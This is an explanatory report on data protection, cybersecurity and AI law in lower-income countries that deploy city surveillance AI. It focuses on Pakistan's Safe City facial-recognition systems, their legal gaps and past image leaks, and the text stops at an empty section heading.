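# Data privacy and security law in lower-income countries that use AI in their cities

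## What city AI systems collect and what data protection law is for

City AI systems are programs that automatically analyse data about people in a city. Typical systems recognise faces in street camera footage, read vehicle number plates, or predict where crime will happen. Governments in lower-income countries (those the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income) often buy them from companies as part of a "safe city" project, sometimes called a "smart city" project, which combines cameras, analysis software and a police control room. Data protection law governs how organisations collect, use, share, keep and secure information about people. Many of the countries that buy these systems have no such law, only a draft, or a law that does not bind the police.

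City surveillance packages resemble one another. *Safety and regulating risks* (Roberts, 2023) describes Chinese banks lending African governments money to buy thousands of cameras from companies such as Huawei and ZTE, along with a control room from which police can follow people through public space in real time. Ghana's package also included 50 number-plate readers at checkpoints and a backup data centre. Eleven African countries have together spent at least US$2 billion on such systems, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Lahore, in Pakistan's Punjab province, has one of the better documented systems.

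### From a face in the street to a police record

Suppose a woman walks past a street camera in Lahore. The camera is one of more than 8,000 that the Punjab Safe Cities Authority, a provincial body, runs from a control centre that Huawei developed. *The Promise and Peril of "Safe City" Initiatives in Pakistan* (Ahmed, 2021) describes a hall there with walls covered in screens, some showing faces as the software matches them against a database. The camera produces the first personal data, a video of the woman with its time and place, which the Authority holds.

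The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2022 on the use of facial recognition technology* (2022) treats video as facial recognition only when further processing makes a person automatically recognisable. The board, which is made up of European Union regulators, issued this version as a consultation draft and later finalised it. Many street cameras do no such processing. In one Punjab city, Dawn reported, 4 of 93 cameras recognised faces and 13 read number plates. But because software does the recognising, an operator can add it to cameras that are already installed, and people in the street would see no difference. The Express Tribune's *PSCA expands facial, number plate recognition* (2025) describes an upgrade of this kind to nearly 8,000 cameras in Lahore.

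When the function is on, the software finds the woman's face in the picture and converts its features into a template, a numerical description of them. The template is biometric data, and whoever runs the software now holds it. If it leaks, she cannot change her face as she could change a telephone number, so the European regulators treat the loss of a template as more serious than the loss of an address.

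The software then compares the template with others. Unlocking a phone requires a comparison with only one other template, while a street camera system compares each template with many. Each comparison produces a similarity score. According to a 2026 briefing by POST, the British parliament's science and technology office, scores run from 0 to 1, and some British police systems disregard any below 0.6. A lower threshold flags more innocent people but misses fewer of the people the police are looking for.

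It matters whose templates a face is compared with. British police use a watch list of people they have a stated reason to look for. Punjab's police have a tool, Face Trace, that draws on far larger files. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Pakistan* (2026), a survey of AI in the country's criminal justice system, counts 16 million records and pictures from the driving-licence office, 1.8 million criminal records, 1.3 million records from police service centres and 300,000 from prisons. Police in Islamabad can also match faces against the database of the National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA), which runs Pakistan's national identity register. Punjab Police (2026) announced its own agreement with NADRA in February, covering biometric, fingerprint and identity services. So the woman may well be in a reference database because she once applied for a driving licence, and several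 agencies hold part of her file.

Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. If a single comparison goes wrong with probability p, the chance of at least one false match in N independent comparisons is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The British government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) puts the chance of a false alert at 1 in 6,000, at worst, when a passer-by is compared with a watch list of 10,000 images, or about one error in 60 million comparisons. At the same error rate, more than one passer-by in four would have at least one false match against the 19.4 million records in Face Trace. This is only an illustration, since errors are not independent, Punjab uses different software, and its operators can set a stricter threshold. But an error rate from a test on a short list, such as this one by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, cannot simply be applied to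 a population register.

If a score passes the threshold, the system sends the police an alert. The alert is new personal data because it records a particular person at a particular place and time, and it may be false. In Britain, an officer on the street then decides what to do and needs reasonable grounds to make an arrest. The European Data Protection Board doubts that a human check is always enough, because the officer starts from a result that may already contain error or bias. London's Metropolitan Police publish a count of correct and false alerts. POST reported that 2,067 of their 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct and that 962 arrests followed. Islamabad's police credit their own system, SkyEye, with about 2,700 arrests since 2023, but give no count of false alerts with that figure.

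Practice differs most in how long the data is kept. British police forces say they immediately delete the biometric data of anyone who does not match, and destroy the watch list after each operation. In Pakistan, software tags the footage with places and events, and SkyEye lets officers reconstruct a suspect's movements from one camera to the next. Islamabad's police reported making arrests within 24 hours of a murder after analysing footage from 250 cameras and reviewing 130 phone call records. Such results are the best argument for keeping footage, but they are also a reason for worry, because this kind of search works only if the cameras have recorded everybody else as well. Prompt deletion limits the damage, but European regulators consider that making the template interferes with a person's rights even if the software discards it seconds later.

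### Number plates and crime prediction

A number-plate reader converts an image of a plate into text and checks it against a register or a list of stolen cars. Plate numbers are not biometric data, because they don't measure anyone's body, and they lead to the vehicle's owner, who may not be the driver. But a series of readings is a log of somebody's journeys, and it is personal data because the register links the plate to a name. The same link lets an authority post fines to the owner. According to Ahmed, Lahore's Safe Cities Authority issued 1.98 million electronic traffic fines in 2020.

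Crime-prediction tools can work without cameras. Islamabad's "Hunch Lab" sorts emergency calls by place, time and type of crime, and marks hotspots on a map. A similar tool in Punjab also uses camera feeds and three years of complaints to the police. The output is about places, and the Blavatnik School of Government found little evidence that Pakistani police score individuals. A resident may therefore be affected without appearing in the output, because the police send more patrols to her neighbourhood. Data protection law is poorly suited to such cases because its rights and duties apply to information about identifiable people.

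### The working vocabulary of a data protection law

Most data protection laws share a small set of terms. Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019) gives typical definitions in the up-to-date text from Kenya Law, the country's official legal publisher.

Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable person, including someone who can be identified indirectly, for instance from location data. The video, the template, the alert and the log of number plates all qualify. Biometric data is personal data produced by technical processing of bodily or behavioural characteristics. The Kenyan Act's examples include fingerprints and earlobe geometry but not the face. The list is open-ended, however, and Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* mention surveillance cameras and facial technology as sources of personal data. The Act classes biometric data as "sensitive",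 which narrows the grounds for using it.

The controller decides why and how an organisation uses personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Nairobi's police surveillance system illustrates the two roles. *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa* (Jili, 2022) describes a national police command centre and a camera network that Huawei and Safaricom, Kenya's largest telecommunications company, were responsible for operating and maintaining. Under the Act's definitions, the police would be the controller and the companies would be processors. A written contract must then limit the companies to following the police's instructions, and a company that goes beyond them becomes legally responsible as a controller itself.

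Every use of personal data needs a lawful basis. The best known is consent, but people cannot meaningfully consent to a street camera. The police do not need consent, because the Kenyan Act also allows processing that is necessary for a public authority's task. Much of the restraint therefore has to come from other duties, such as the impact assessment, a written study that the controller must complete before starting any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. In it, the controller must describe the planned system, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. In Kenya, the controller must submit the assessment sixty days before the processing begins.

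A data protection authority enforces these rules. Kenya's is the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, which can investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint, summon witnesses, inspect public bodies as well as companies, and impose fines.

### Five kinds of rule that people confuse

A government criticized for its cameras can usually cite a law on privacy or computers. Whether that law helps ordinary people depends on what kind of law it is, and the label can be misleading. The Blavatnik School of Government describes Pakistan's Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act of 2016 as the country's primary cybersecurity statute, but the act works mainly by defining crimes.

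*A constitutional right to privacy*, such as Article 14 of Pakistan's constitution or Article 31 of Kenya's, binds the state itself. A court can use it to stop a surveillance programme or strike down the statute behind it, which no regulator can do. But the right is only a sentence or two long, and it doesn't limit how long the police may keep footage or make any official responsible for checking. A woman whose face the police had scanned would have to find out, get a lawyer and go to court, most likely after the harm was done. Roberts reports that the countries his team studied (Ghana, Malawi, Morocco, Nigeria and Zambia) all guarantee privacy in their constitutions and that violations continue anyway.

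*A data protection law* turns the general right to privacy into everyday duties, and Kenya's Data Protection Act states this purpose in its opening words. Under such a law, a person can ask what a controller holds about them, have false data corrected or deleted, and complain to the data protection authority without first going to court. The impact assessment applies before cameras are switched on, while plans are still easy to change. The law does not normally forbid a technology, and a state exemption, a clause that frees public bodies from some or all of the law's duties, can cover the police.

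*A cybersecurity law* protects networks and databases, typically by requiring those who run important systems to guard them and report attacks. This lowers the risk that an outsider copies the woman's template, but it doesn't address whether the police should have made the template. Officers can still use a secure system to track a journalist. The two fields overlap because data protection laws also contain security duties. In Kenya, for example, a data controller must tell the Commissioner within 72 hours about a breach that puts people at real risk of harm.

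*A cybercrime law* punishes people after the fact. If a thief used the woman's identity data, the state could prosecute under the Pakistani Act of 2016. The Act would do nothing about an officer who used the system as the government intended. It could also be used against her, because it makes it a crime to spread information that one knows or has reason to believe is false and that is likely to cause fear or unrest. A strict cybercrime law can therefore give citizens more reason to fear the police without increasing their control over their data.

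*An AI law* regulates the software and its uses. It can require accuracy tests and human oversight, or ban a practice such as live face-matching in public places. It can also cover a hotspot map that names nobody. It need not give people any right to see or correct their own files, so it complements a data protection law but cannot replace one. Pakistan had no AI statute as of July 2026. Its National AI Policy of 2025 proposes human oversight, outside audits and a public register of government systems, but a policy is not enforceable in the way a statute is. Richer countries have gaps too. POST notes that Britain has no act of parliament specific to facial recognition. Its police rely on common law, general statutes and codes of practice.

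### Which countries count as lower-income

The World Bank classifies countries every July by gross national income per person in the previous year. For the year to June 2027, the lower-middle-income range is $1,176 to $4,635, according to figures reproduced by the British Chamber of Commerce Philippines. Low-income countries fall below that range, and upper-middle-income countries fall above it, up to $14,375. Pakistan, India, Bangladesh, Kenya and Nigeria are lower-middle-income countries, and Uganda and Mozambique are low-income countries.

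The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) lists five countries that left the lower-middle income band in July 2026: Jordan, Micronesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Viet Nam. Sri Lanka only just crossed the threshold, and its cameras and privacy law did not change that day. Most research on Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Viet Nam also dates from their years in the lower band, so all three remain useful as near comparisons.

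South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, is relevant because its data protection authority has challenged a police purchase of facial recognition, a step with few precedents in poorer countries. Britain and the European Union are much richer, but their police and regulators have published error rates, deletion rules and legal tests in unusual detail.

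## Which countries have a data protection law and which do not

About three-quarters of the world's countries have a data protection law, and several lower-income countries have joined them since mid-2025. Published totals differ, partly because researchers count different things and partly because a regulator may not start work until years after parliament passes the law.

### The world totals

Sweden enacted the first national data privacy law in 1973. By March 2025, 172 countries had one, according to the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf (2025) in *172 countries with data privacy laws*. An average of 3.3 countries a year adopted their first such law over those 52 years, but the average since 2020 is 5.4. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf (2025) counted 12 countries that did so in 2023 and 2024. This was the ninth such survey, and the first in which he concluded that revisions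 of existing laws now matter more than new ones.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body, keeps a directory with a higher total. Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* reports laws in 179 of 240 jurisdictions and drafts in another eight. The United Nations has only 193 members, so the list of 240 must include territories that make their own rules. The difference between 172 and 179 therefore does not show that seven countries passed laws between the two counts.

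Simpson estimates that data protection laws cover 6.6 billion people, about 80% of the world's population. The remaining fifth includes Americans protected only by state or sectoral laws, so not everyone in it lives in a poor country. The estimate also leaves out Pakistan and Bangladesh because it treats both as still considering drafts, but that is out of date for Bangladesh, which has more than 170 million people.

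In 2021, the UN classed 46 countries as "least developed". *Least developed countries still lag behind in cyberlaw reforms* (2022), published by the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, puts the share of these countries with privacy and data protection laws at 48% in 2021, up from 43% a year earlier. The share for all countries was 71%. More of the least developed countries, 70%, had a cybercrime law.

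The figure of 48% is now too low. Tanzania and The Gambia had bills awaiting approval when UNCTAD surveyed them, and both have since passed them. Djibouti, Burundi and Bangladesh have also passed laws. Those five countries would bring the share of the 2021 group to about 59%, or higher if others have legislated since.

### Counting Africa's laws

The April 2026 version of *Data Governance Across Africa*, from Strathmore University's technology-law centre in Nairobi, CIPIT, covers 54 states. It lists 44 with a data protection law and seven without, leaving three unaccounted for. It also lists 37 with a working data protection authority and 17 without.

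In early 2026, the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative named the countries that still lacked a data protection law, or at least a strong one, in a statement carried by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. It listed Western Sahara, which a list of 54 states appears to leave out, and ten others: the Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Libya, Mozambique, Namibia, Sierra Leone, South Sudan and Sudan. Subtracting CIPIT's count of 44 laws from 54 states also leaves ten, so that count is probably sound, but CIPIT's count of countries without a law is probably too low.

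In its *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)* (2026), the consultancy Tech Hive Advisory expected progress on new laws during 2026 in seven of those ten countries, all except the Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea and Guinea-Bissau. CIPIT may have counted only countries with a bill under way, though this is a guess from matching the two lists. Tech Hive counts "about 45" laws, and the extra one could be a weak law that only some trackers accept.

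The correction also affects the number of countries that have a law but no working authority to enforce it. Of the 17 countries without a working authority, ten have a law if the other seven have none, and that number falls to seven if ten have none. More than seven of the 44 laws would lack an authority if CIPIT's 37 working authorities include some in countries without a law. Tech Hive mentions one such authority in Mozambique, which runs an online platform for reporting breaches although the country's data protection law is still pending.

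Trackers also disagree about when a law begins to count. Burundi's National Assembly unanimously adopted a data protection bill on 15 January 2026, partly to support a biometric national identity card, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Burundi lawmakers approve data protection framework as digitalisation accelerates* (2026). Paradigm Initiative counted the law as enacted that month, but as of 28 January the president apparently still had to sign it, according to the online tracker Data Protection Africa. The law firm Morrison Foerster dates the law to 10 March, with effect from the same day. In April, a guide from another law firm, DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Burundi*, still described the country as having no specific law on personal data.

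### Five stages from no law to a working regulator

A five-level scale shows the differences between countries better than a yes or no. The main question at each level is what a person can do after a street camera has recorded her face.

At the lowest stage, a country has neither a data protection law nor a bill, and residents can at best rely on the constitution. At the next stage, the government has published a policy or drafted a bill, which may promise rights that residents cannot enforce against the police. At the middle stage, parliament has passed a law, but its main duties have not yet taken effect. Agencies can prepare for those duties or keep buying cameras under the old rules.

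On the fourth step, the law is in force but the country has no working data protection authority. Data controllers have legal duties, and a person may be able to sue, but no regulator takes complaints or inspects the control room. On the highest step, an authority exists and handles cases, but it may still be unable or unwilling to act against the police.

| Country | Legal status | Dates and latest known position |
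|---|---|---|
| Eritrea | No law or bill | No strong law in early 2026, and no sign of a bill |
| Pakistan | Policy or bill only | Data Governance Policy of 2026; general law still awaited in July 2026 |
| Nepal | Policy or bill only, beside an older Privacy Act | Personal Data Protection Policy of 2025; no independent authority in March 2026 |
| Namibia | Policy or bill only | Bill under review at the justice ministry, according to the 2026/27 budget papers |
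| Sri Lanka | Law passed, main duties apparently not in force | Act of March 2022; authority since 2023; start dates still awaited in August 2026 |
| Djibouti | Law in force, no working authority | Digital Code passed in June 2025; commission not yet established in early 2026 |
| Burundi | Law in force, no sign yet of a working authority | Law of 10 March 2026, effective the same day |
| Bangladesh | Law in force, no working authority | Ordinance of late 2025; parliament adopted it in April 2026, with the authority still to come |
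| The Gambia | Law signed, regulator named but not clearly at work | Passed in 2025; recorded as signed by 15 July 2026 |
| Kenya | Law in force, working authority | Act of 2019; more than 110 decisions in 2025 |

Pakistan does not yet have a data protection law. The lawyer Mohsin Saleem Ullah (2026) points out in *A data policy without a spine* that the country's new data policy describes such a law as still to come. Chambers' legal guide *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) describes only a draft bill.

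Nepal is harder to place because it already has a Privacy Act, which a lenient tracker could count as a data protection law. *Nepal's digital crossroads* (Perera, 2026) summarises the views of Avash Mainali, a researcher for the regional think tank LIRNEasia, who regards the Privacy Act and the Electronic Transactions Act as a patchwork that leaves state institutions with broad powers to collect data and citizens with little control over it. Mainali wants Nepal to create enforceable rights and an independent authority, among other things. The 2025 policy provides neither, so Nepal appears beside Pakistan in the table, though it has somewhat more law.

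Namibia's data protection bill has moved slowly. In June 2025 the speaker of the National Assembly listed it among several laws in preparation, according to The Brief's *Namibia finalising AI, data security laws* (2025). In January 2026 the government promised to fast-track its "long-delayed" data protection and cybercrime legislation (CGTN, 2026). Kaira's *Cybercrime bill heads to parliament* later reported, citing the budget papers, that the government expected to submit the cybercrime bill within the month. The cabinet committee on legislation had approved the data protection bill, but it had gone to the justice ministry for further review. The bill would establish Namibia's supervisory authority, so the country will not have one until the bill becomes law, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026).

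Sri Lanka, now an upper-middle-income country, created its data protection regulator before bringing the rules into force. Parliament passed the Personal Data Protection Act in March 2022, and the Data Protection Authority of Sri Lanka got its board in August 2023. The government had planned to bring the remaining provisions into force on 18 March 2025, but an amending act replaced that date with a phased start. In its *Personal Data Protection Circular* (2026), issued to public bodies in August, the authority said it expected the government to announce new dates soon. It will not investigate complaints until the relevant provisions start. The Sri Lanka Gazette (2026) published an order under the act's opening section on 22 July, so part of the timetable may already be fixed.

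Djibouti's National Assembly passed a Digital Code on 30 June 2025 (Mondaq, *National Assembly of the Republic of Djibouti approves Digital Code*), and the code includes a book on personal data. Article 14 of that book covers reporting security breaches to a national commission (Journal officiel de Djibouti, *Code numérique*, 2025). Controllers also need the commission's permission before they begin high-risk processing (Tech Hive Advisory, *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (September-October 2025)*, 2025). But the government had not yet established the commission in autumn 2025, and Morrison Foerster still listed it as "not yet established" in early 2026, so agencies would have had no way to get the permission the code requires.

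Bangladesh legislated in two steps, and sources disagree on the date of the first, the Personal Data Protection Ordinance. Greenleaf and Al Razi, in *Bangladesh’s unconventional data privacy Ordinance*, date it to 9 October 2025, whereas Bangladesh Government Press' *Extraordinary Gazette of November 2025* (2025) lists it under 6 November. Most of it took effect at once, except the sections on complaints and offences and one on a chief data officer, so people had rights before they had a way to complain about violations.

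An interim government issued the ordinance, and the parliament elected in February 2026 had to decide whether to keep it. DigiBanglaTech's *Cyber Security Statute Strengthened* (2026) quotes Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, an adviser to the former interim government, as saying that parliament had adopted the ordinance by 10 April and that the new government now had to establish a National Data Authority. By June, a reader's letter in The Financial Express, *Is privacy truly protected in Bangladesh?* (2026), discussed the Personal Data Protection Act, 2026, as an enacted law.

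The sources conflict most over The Gambia. Paradigm Initiative dates the country's law to September 2025, while a software vendor's page, ConsentStack's *PDPP Act 2025*, gives 7 November. The National Assembly reported in an official review of its work in 2025 that the bill had passed all stages and was awaiting the president's assent. Yet Oloyede and Adaramola, in *Review of Gambia's Personal Data Protection and Privacy Act, 2025*, treat it as enacted. The journalist Fatou Krubally also describes a campaign in which officials explained the act to chiefs, councillors and police officers around the country.

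The Gambia has a data protection law, but the official register of bills does not show when it began. The register's entry, the National Assembly of The Gambia's *Data Protection and Privacy Bill, 2024* (2026), has the status "Assented". A staff member updated the entry on 15 July 2026, but the president could have signed the bill at any time before then. The bill's title also differs slightly from that of the 2025 act, which may explain some of the confusion. The act makes the existing Information Commission the regulator, so The Gambia does not have to create a new authority. But the commission already handles access to government information, and Oloyede and Adaramola warn that it will need money and technical experts to regulate data protection as well.

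Kenya is the only country in the table whose data protection authority is clearly operating. The Republic of Congo inaugurated its data protection commission only in early 2026, after a decree of 31 December appointed the commission's leaders.

### AI statutes and AI strategies

None of the African countries in the table appears to have a binding AI statute, and Pakistan has only an AI policy, from 2025. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes standalone AI legislation in Africa as still at an early stage. It counts about 13 African countries with an AI strategy or draft policy in July 2025, of which only Kenya is in the table. None of these strategies and drafts is binding. The count doesn't cover Asia, so it gives no information on Bangladesh, Nepal or Sri Lanka.

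Kenya also has an AI bill from 2023, which would set up a professional society for robotics and AI and require licences for these technologies. Critics consider it too narrow and hard to enforce. In early 2026 a government committee was drafting a national AI policy. A petition demanding that the government publish one was before the High Court, which had agreed to treat it as urgent. Namibia was preparing an AI bill in June 2025. Djibouti had only begun work on an AI strategy by early 2026.

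Proposals in Nigeria and Zimbabwe suggest what a statute might add. Four combined AI bills passed their second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives in December 2024. One would require AI systems to comply with privacy and data protection laws, and provides for penalties. Unlike the European Union's AI Act, it does not sort systems by level of risk, so it would not impose stricter rules on facial recognition in the street. Zimbabwe's strategy for 2026–2030 proposes an AI act and compulsory ethical impact assessments for high-risk projects, which could well include police cameras if parliament enacts the proposal.

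AI strategies are a poor guide to what governments will do. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) compared the strategies and policy frameworks of 13 African countries and the African Union. Every document heavily emphasised economic development, but attention to safety varied widely. They rated it medium to high in Kenya's strategy and low in those of Zambia and Egypt. They caution that governments often promise more in such documents than they can carry out. For now, Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 is more useful than the country's AI strategy to a Kenyan who objects to a police camera.

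## A city with facial recognition and no general law: Pakistan

Pakistan has facial recognition on city streets and an identity register that police can search by face, but no general data protection law. Other laws cover some of this data. How much they help a Lahore resident whose face a street camera has recorded depends on whether she can find out what the authorities hold about her, correct it, limit how long they keep it, and claim damages if someone misuses it.

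### The systems in Lahore and Islamabad

Islamabad's project came first. According to Ahmed, the government planned it after the 2008 bombing of the capital's Marriott Hotel and took out a large Chinese loan, but the project then lapsed for a few years. Huawei and the identity agency NADRA completed it in 2016 for US$125 million. A NADRA director general headed the project in January 2019, according to The Express Tribune's *Police deny photos are of Islamabad* (2019). The agency that keeps the country's identity records was therefore also partly in charge of the capital's cameras from the start.

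Lahore's control centre followed in January 2018, under a Huawei contract worth Rs12 billion, then about US$100 million. In August 2025, the Punjab Safe Cities Authority announced an upgrade that would add facial recognition to nearly 8,000 of the city's cameras. Until then, only 600 had it, The Express Tribune reported.

The Authority is also gaining access to cameras it does not own. In July 2025 it invited shops, offices, petrol stations and business centres to connect their cameras to its network, according to APP's *PSCA launches private camera integration*. By December, members of the public could send live video from their phones to the control room. The Authority says this is only for emergencies. According to ProPakistani's *Pakistan’s New Safe City Camera Feature is a Privacy Nightmare* (2025), such video could help in a crime or an accident, but there are no transparent rules on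 who may see, share or keep it.

Police in both cities also have links to NADRA's identity register. *Digital Policing in Pakistan* (2026), a critical study by the Human Rights Research Center, a US non-profit, found no public guidelines on when police may use facial recognition, how far back they may trace somebody's movements, or when they may track a protest. Police decide these matters themselves, without a warrant or later review.

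### What the police say the cameras achieve

Pakistani cities have suffered decades of terrorist attacks and other violence, and officials present the cameras as a response. Besides the roughly 2,700 arrests since 2023, Islamabad's police credit their SkyEye system with improving dispatch by nearly 45% and reducing property crime and the most serious offences, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. If patrols do reach emergencies much sooner, residents clearly benefit.

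These are the police's own figures, and the Blavatnik School of Government cites no independent evaluation of them. The school describes the 45% figure as an improvement in dispatch rates in one place and in dispatch time in another, which are different measures. Some "AI-linked" arrests might have happened without the software, and some may not have led to convictions. Faster dispatch may also be due more to the control room and its emergency-call system than to facial recognition, in which case the police could keep most of that benefit without scanning faces.

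The evidence from Lahore is older and mixed. In 2021, Ahmed found that the Punjab authority was the only one publishing any results, and only irregularly, in press releases without benchmarks. The government's own crime data showed fewer rapes, abductions, murders, burglaries and car snatchings, but more of some other serious and violent crimes. Crime rises and falls for many reasons, so these figures cannot show whether the cameras work.

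Lahore's broken cameras could provide a better test of whether cameras reduce crime. *Two years on, safe city cameras still inoperative* (Ilyas, 2022) reported that nearly half of the city's cameras stopped working in 2020 because of a dispute with Huawei, and that some had been out of order for more than two years by September 2022. It also reported that crime had increased as a result. A researcher could check this by comparing streets that lost their cameras with similar streets that kept them, before and after the failure.

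Pakistan has already run a more demanding test of another AI tool in its justice system. In a trial of 1,559 judges in 118 courts, researchers gave one group an AI assistant and training designed for it, a second group the assistant and only general training, and a third group training but no assistant. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that the assistant with targeted training raised the number of cases resolved by 6.3%. Police could test a camera upgrade similarly by introducing it first in randomly chosen districts.

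### What existing law gives a Lahore resident

Article 14 of the constitution is the broadest protection. According to Saifullah Khan's *Pakistan can no longer wait for personal data protection law* (2026), it covers the dignity of the individual and the privacy of the home. On a street, a resident would therefore have to rely on dignity or on a wider reading of privacy. The Human Rights Research Center favours a reading that covers any place where a person reasonably expects privacy, but a government lawyer could reply that nobody expects privacy at a busy crossroads.

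A high court that accepted the wider reading could in principle order the Authority to disclose, correct or delete a record, but a case can take years. Salman Sufi, a social activist, petitioned the Lahore High Court in 2019 to declare cameras in public places unconstitutional if no sign warned people about them. The case was still pending in January 2022, according to Dawn.

Under section 16 of the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act of 2016, anyone who obtains, sells, possesses, transmits or uses another person's identity information "without authorization" faces up to three years in prison, a fine of up to Rs5 million, or both. According to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Pakistan*, a victim can also ask the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, the telecoms regulator, to secure the data, destroy it or block access to it. This could help a woman whose picture has appeared on a website.

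However, officers who run the cameras under a provincial statute will argue that they are authorised to do so. The offence also does not oblige them to tell her what they hold or to delete it after a fixed period. The definition of identity information is narrow, covering information that identifies or authenticates someone and enables access to data or an information system. A face template might qualify, but a list of the places where cameras recorded her car might not. She could get damages only after a criminal conviction, if at all.

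The law behind the cameras, *The Punjab Safe Cities Authority Act 2016* (Provincial Assembly of the Punjab, 2016), created an authority with the chief minister as its chair and a senior police officer as its chief executive. None of the act's 21 sections gives residents a right to see or correct their data or limits how long the Authority may keep it. The act requires the Authority to set up "an effective oversight mechanism" but does not require the mechanism to be independent. The Auditor General checks only the Authority's accounts.

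Section 16 of the act bars any suit or prosecution over something the Authority or its staff did, or intended to do, in good faith. An officer who sold a woman's picture would presumably lose this protection. But if the software matched her face to the wrong person and the police arrested her, the staff could say they had made an honest mistake, so her claim for damages would be weak. Critics of facial recognition worry most about this situation.

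Under section 17, the Punjab act prevails over any conflicting law. An ordinary statute cannot override the constitution, but this clause could weaken claims under other statutes. A national data protection law should therefore state plainly that it takes precedence over the Punjab act.

Punjab can act without the national parliament. Under sections 18 and 19, the provincial government can make rules and the Authority can make regulations, so either could set a deletion deadline or create a procedure for access requests. The Authority adopted data regulations in 2016 and fuller privacy procedures in 2020, which cover how staff use, share and handle data. Ahmed considered the 2020 procedures inadequate without a national law. The Punjab Planning & Development Department's *Data Processing Protocols* (2026) are meant to "support" departments and provincial authorities in handling personal data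 securely. The word "support" suggests that they are advice to officials, which a resident could hardly enforce in court.

*The NADRA Ordinance* of 2000, which governs the identity register, comes closest to offering a routine way to correct data, because a citizen can apply to NADRA to change wrong details on an identity card. But correcting a date of birth in the register does not remove a false alert from a police file, and nobody can ask to be deleted from a register that is supposed to contain every citizen. Saifullah Khan complains that no comprehensive law governs how public bodies use, share and retain such data.

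Pakistan has almost no record of privacy enforcement. Chambers reported no known fines for breaches of individual privacy as of January 2026, and it attributes the lack of dedicated privacy lawsuits to the country having no data protection law.

### "The citizens, therefore, should not have access to it"

Kamran Khan, then the Authority's director general, said it kept its records closed because the information was "sensitive", as it concerned law and order and national security, and giving it to citizens could be dangerous. Intelligence agencies and the armed forces, however, could have it when they needed it. Ali's *Life under Big Brother's watch*, first published in 2021, reports these remarks and Khan's admission that there was "still a long way to go" to stop intelligence officials from interfering in the Authority's affairs.

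The security argument is reasonable for some records, such as watch lists, because a suspect who could ask whether he was on one would learn that the police were looking for him. But it is a poor reason to refuse every request, including a driver's request to see the evidence for a traffic fine. An authority can protect the privacy of other people in footage by obscuring them before releasing it. Chambers describes a case in which Pakistan's Information Commission ordered something similar for documents, granting access to a housing society's records once officials had redacted information that affected other members' privacy.

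Freedom-of-information requests have not produced camera footage either. Several people requested Islamabad footage that might explain the abductions of Tahir Dawar, a police officer, and Matiullah Jan, a journalist. The barrister Yasir Latif Hamdani told Ali that the requests failed because the law exempts intelligence and security bodies.

A 2025 case in Lahore shows how evidence can be lost when a request for it is refused. Police had accused Nasira Ashfaq's husband of a drug offence. Ashfaq believed that camera footage and phone records would clear him, and alleged that officers had demanded money for his release. *LHC orders fix of Safe City cameras* (Yasif, 2025) reports that she applied to senior police officers and then to the Authority, without success. A lower court dismissed her request, saying it would interfere with the investigation. By the time she petitioned the Lahore High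 Court, the Authority had disposed of the recordings.

The high court ruled that a justice of the peace, a role certain judges hold by office, can direct the police to obtain Safe City footage, according to Business Recorder. This gives accused people a limited remedy. The footage goes into the police file, and only for a criminal case, so the ruling does not let ordinary residents see their own records. The case also complicates the usual demand for quick deletion. A sound retention rule would delete most footage early but let a person who needs a recording as evidence have it preserved before then.

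### The leaked pictures

In January 2019, pictures of couples in their cars spread on social media. Dawn's *Leaked Safe City images spark concern among citizens* (2019) reports that the Islamabad police traced the cars' owners and concluded that the pictures did not come from the capital. One owner said the camera had caught him in Lahore. Another had sold his car to someone who lived there. A third, who worked at a hospital in Bahawalpur, had been visiting Lahore when the picture was taken.

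The Punjab authority denied that the pictures came from its cameras. A critic quoted by Digital Rights Monitor replied that the high, consistent camera angle made the source obvious, so officials were either misleading the public or unaware that someone had broken into their system. Ali also cites newspaper reports that most of the images came from the authority's Lahore cameras. The pictures probably did come from Lahore, but it is unclear whether an employee, another agency or a hacker obtained them.

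Three years after the leak, the Lahore High Court ordered an inquiry as part of Sufi's case. The judge told Sufi's lawyer to supply a list of breaches for the Authority's chief operating officer to examine, which meant the Authority would be investigating itself. An independent regulator with power to inspect the access logs could have started in 2019, when the evidence was fresh.

Punjab officials had given assurances about privacy and security. In 2018, the Authority's chief operating officer said it followed its privacy policy "in letter and spirit" and that agencies could obtain data only through set procedures, according to UrduPoint's *Punjab Safe Cities Authority A National Security Project*. Business Recorder reported that, at a conference the Authority held on its privacy procedures, its managing director said staff had limited access to data and worked under constant supervision,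 and a retired judge called the Authority's steps satisfactory. These assurances gave the couples in the pictures no way to check them.

Islamabad had its own leak in 2016, which included photographs of girls. Four people lost their jobs over it. By 2019, the system logged each user's name, the time and the camera, and staff could not take phones or memory sticks into the control room. But a senior officer told Dawn that three other authorities also used and controlled the cameras, so rules for one room could not prevent every leak.

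Also in 2019, thieves stole thousands of people's records from a provincial government server connected to the Authority and sold them through Facebook groups, Ali reports. The records included identity-card details, family information, criminal histories, hotel stays and phone use. Ali also mentions an unconfirmed allegation that Huawei received data from the Lahore cameras without the authorities' knowledge.

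### The breach at the identity register

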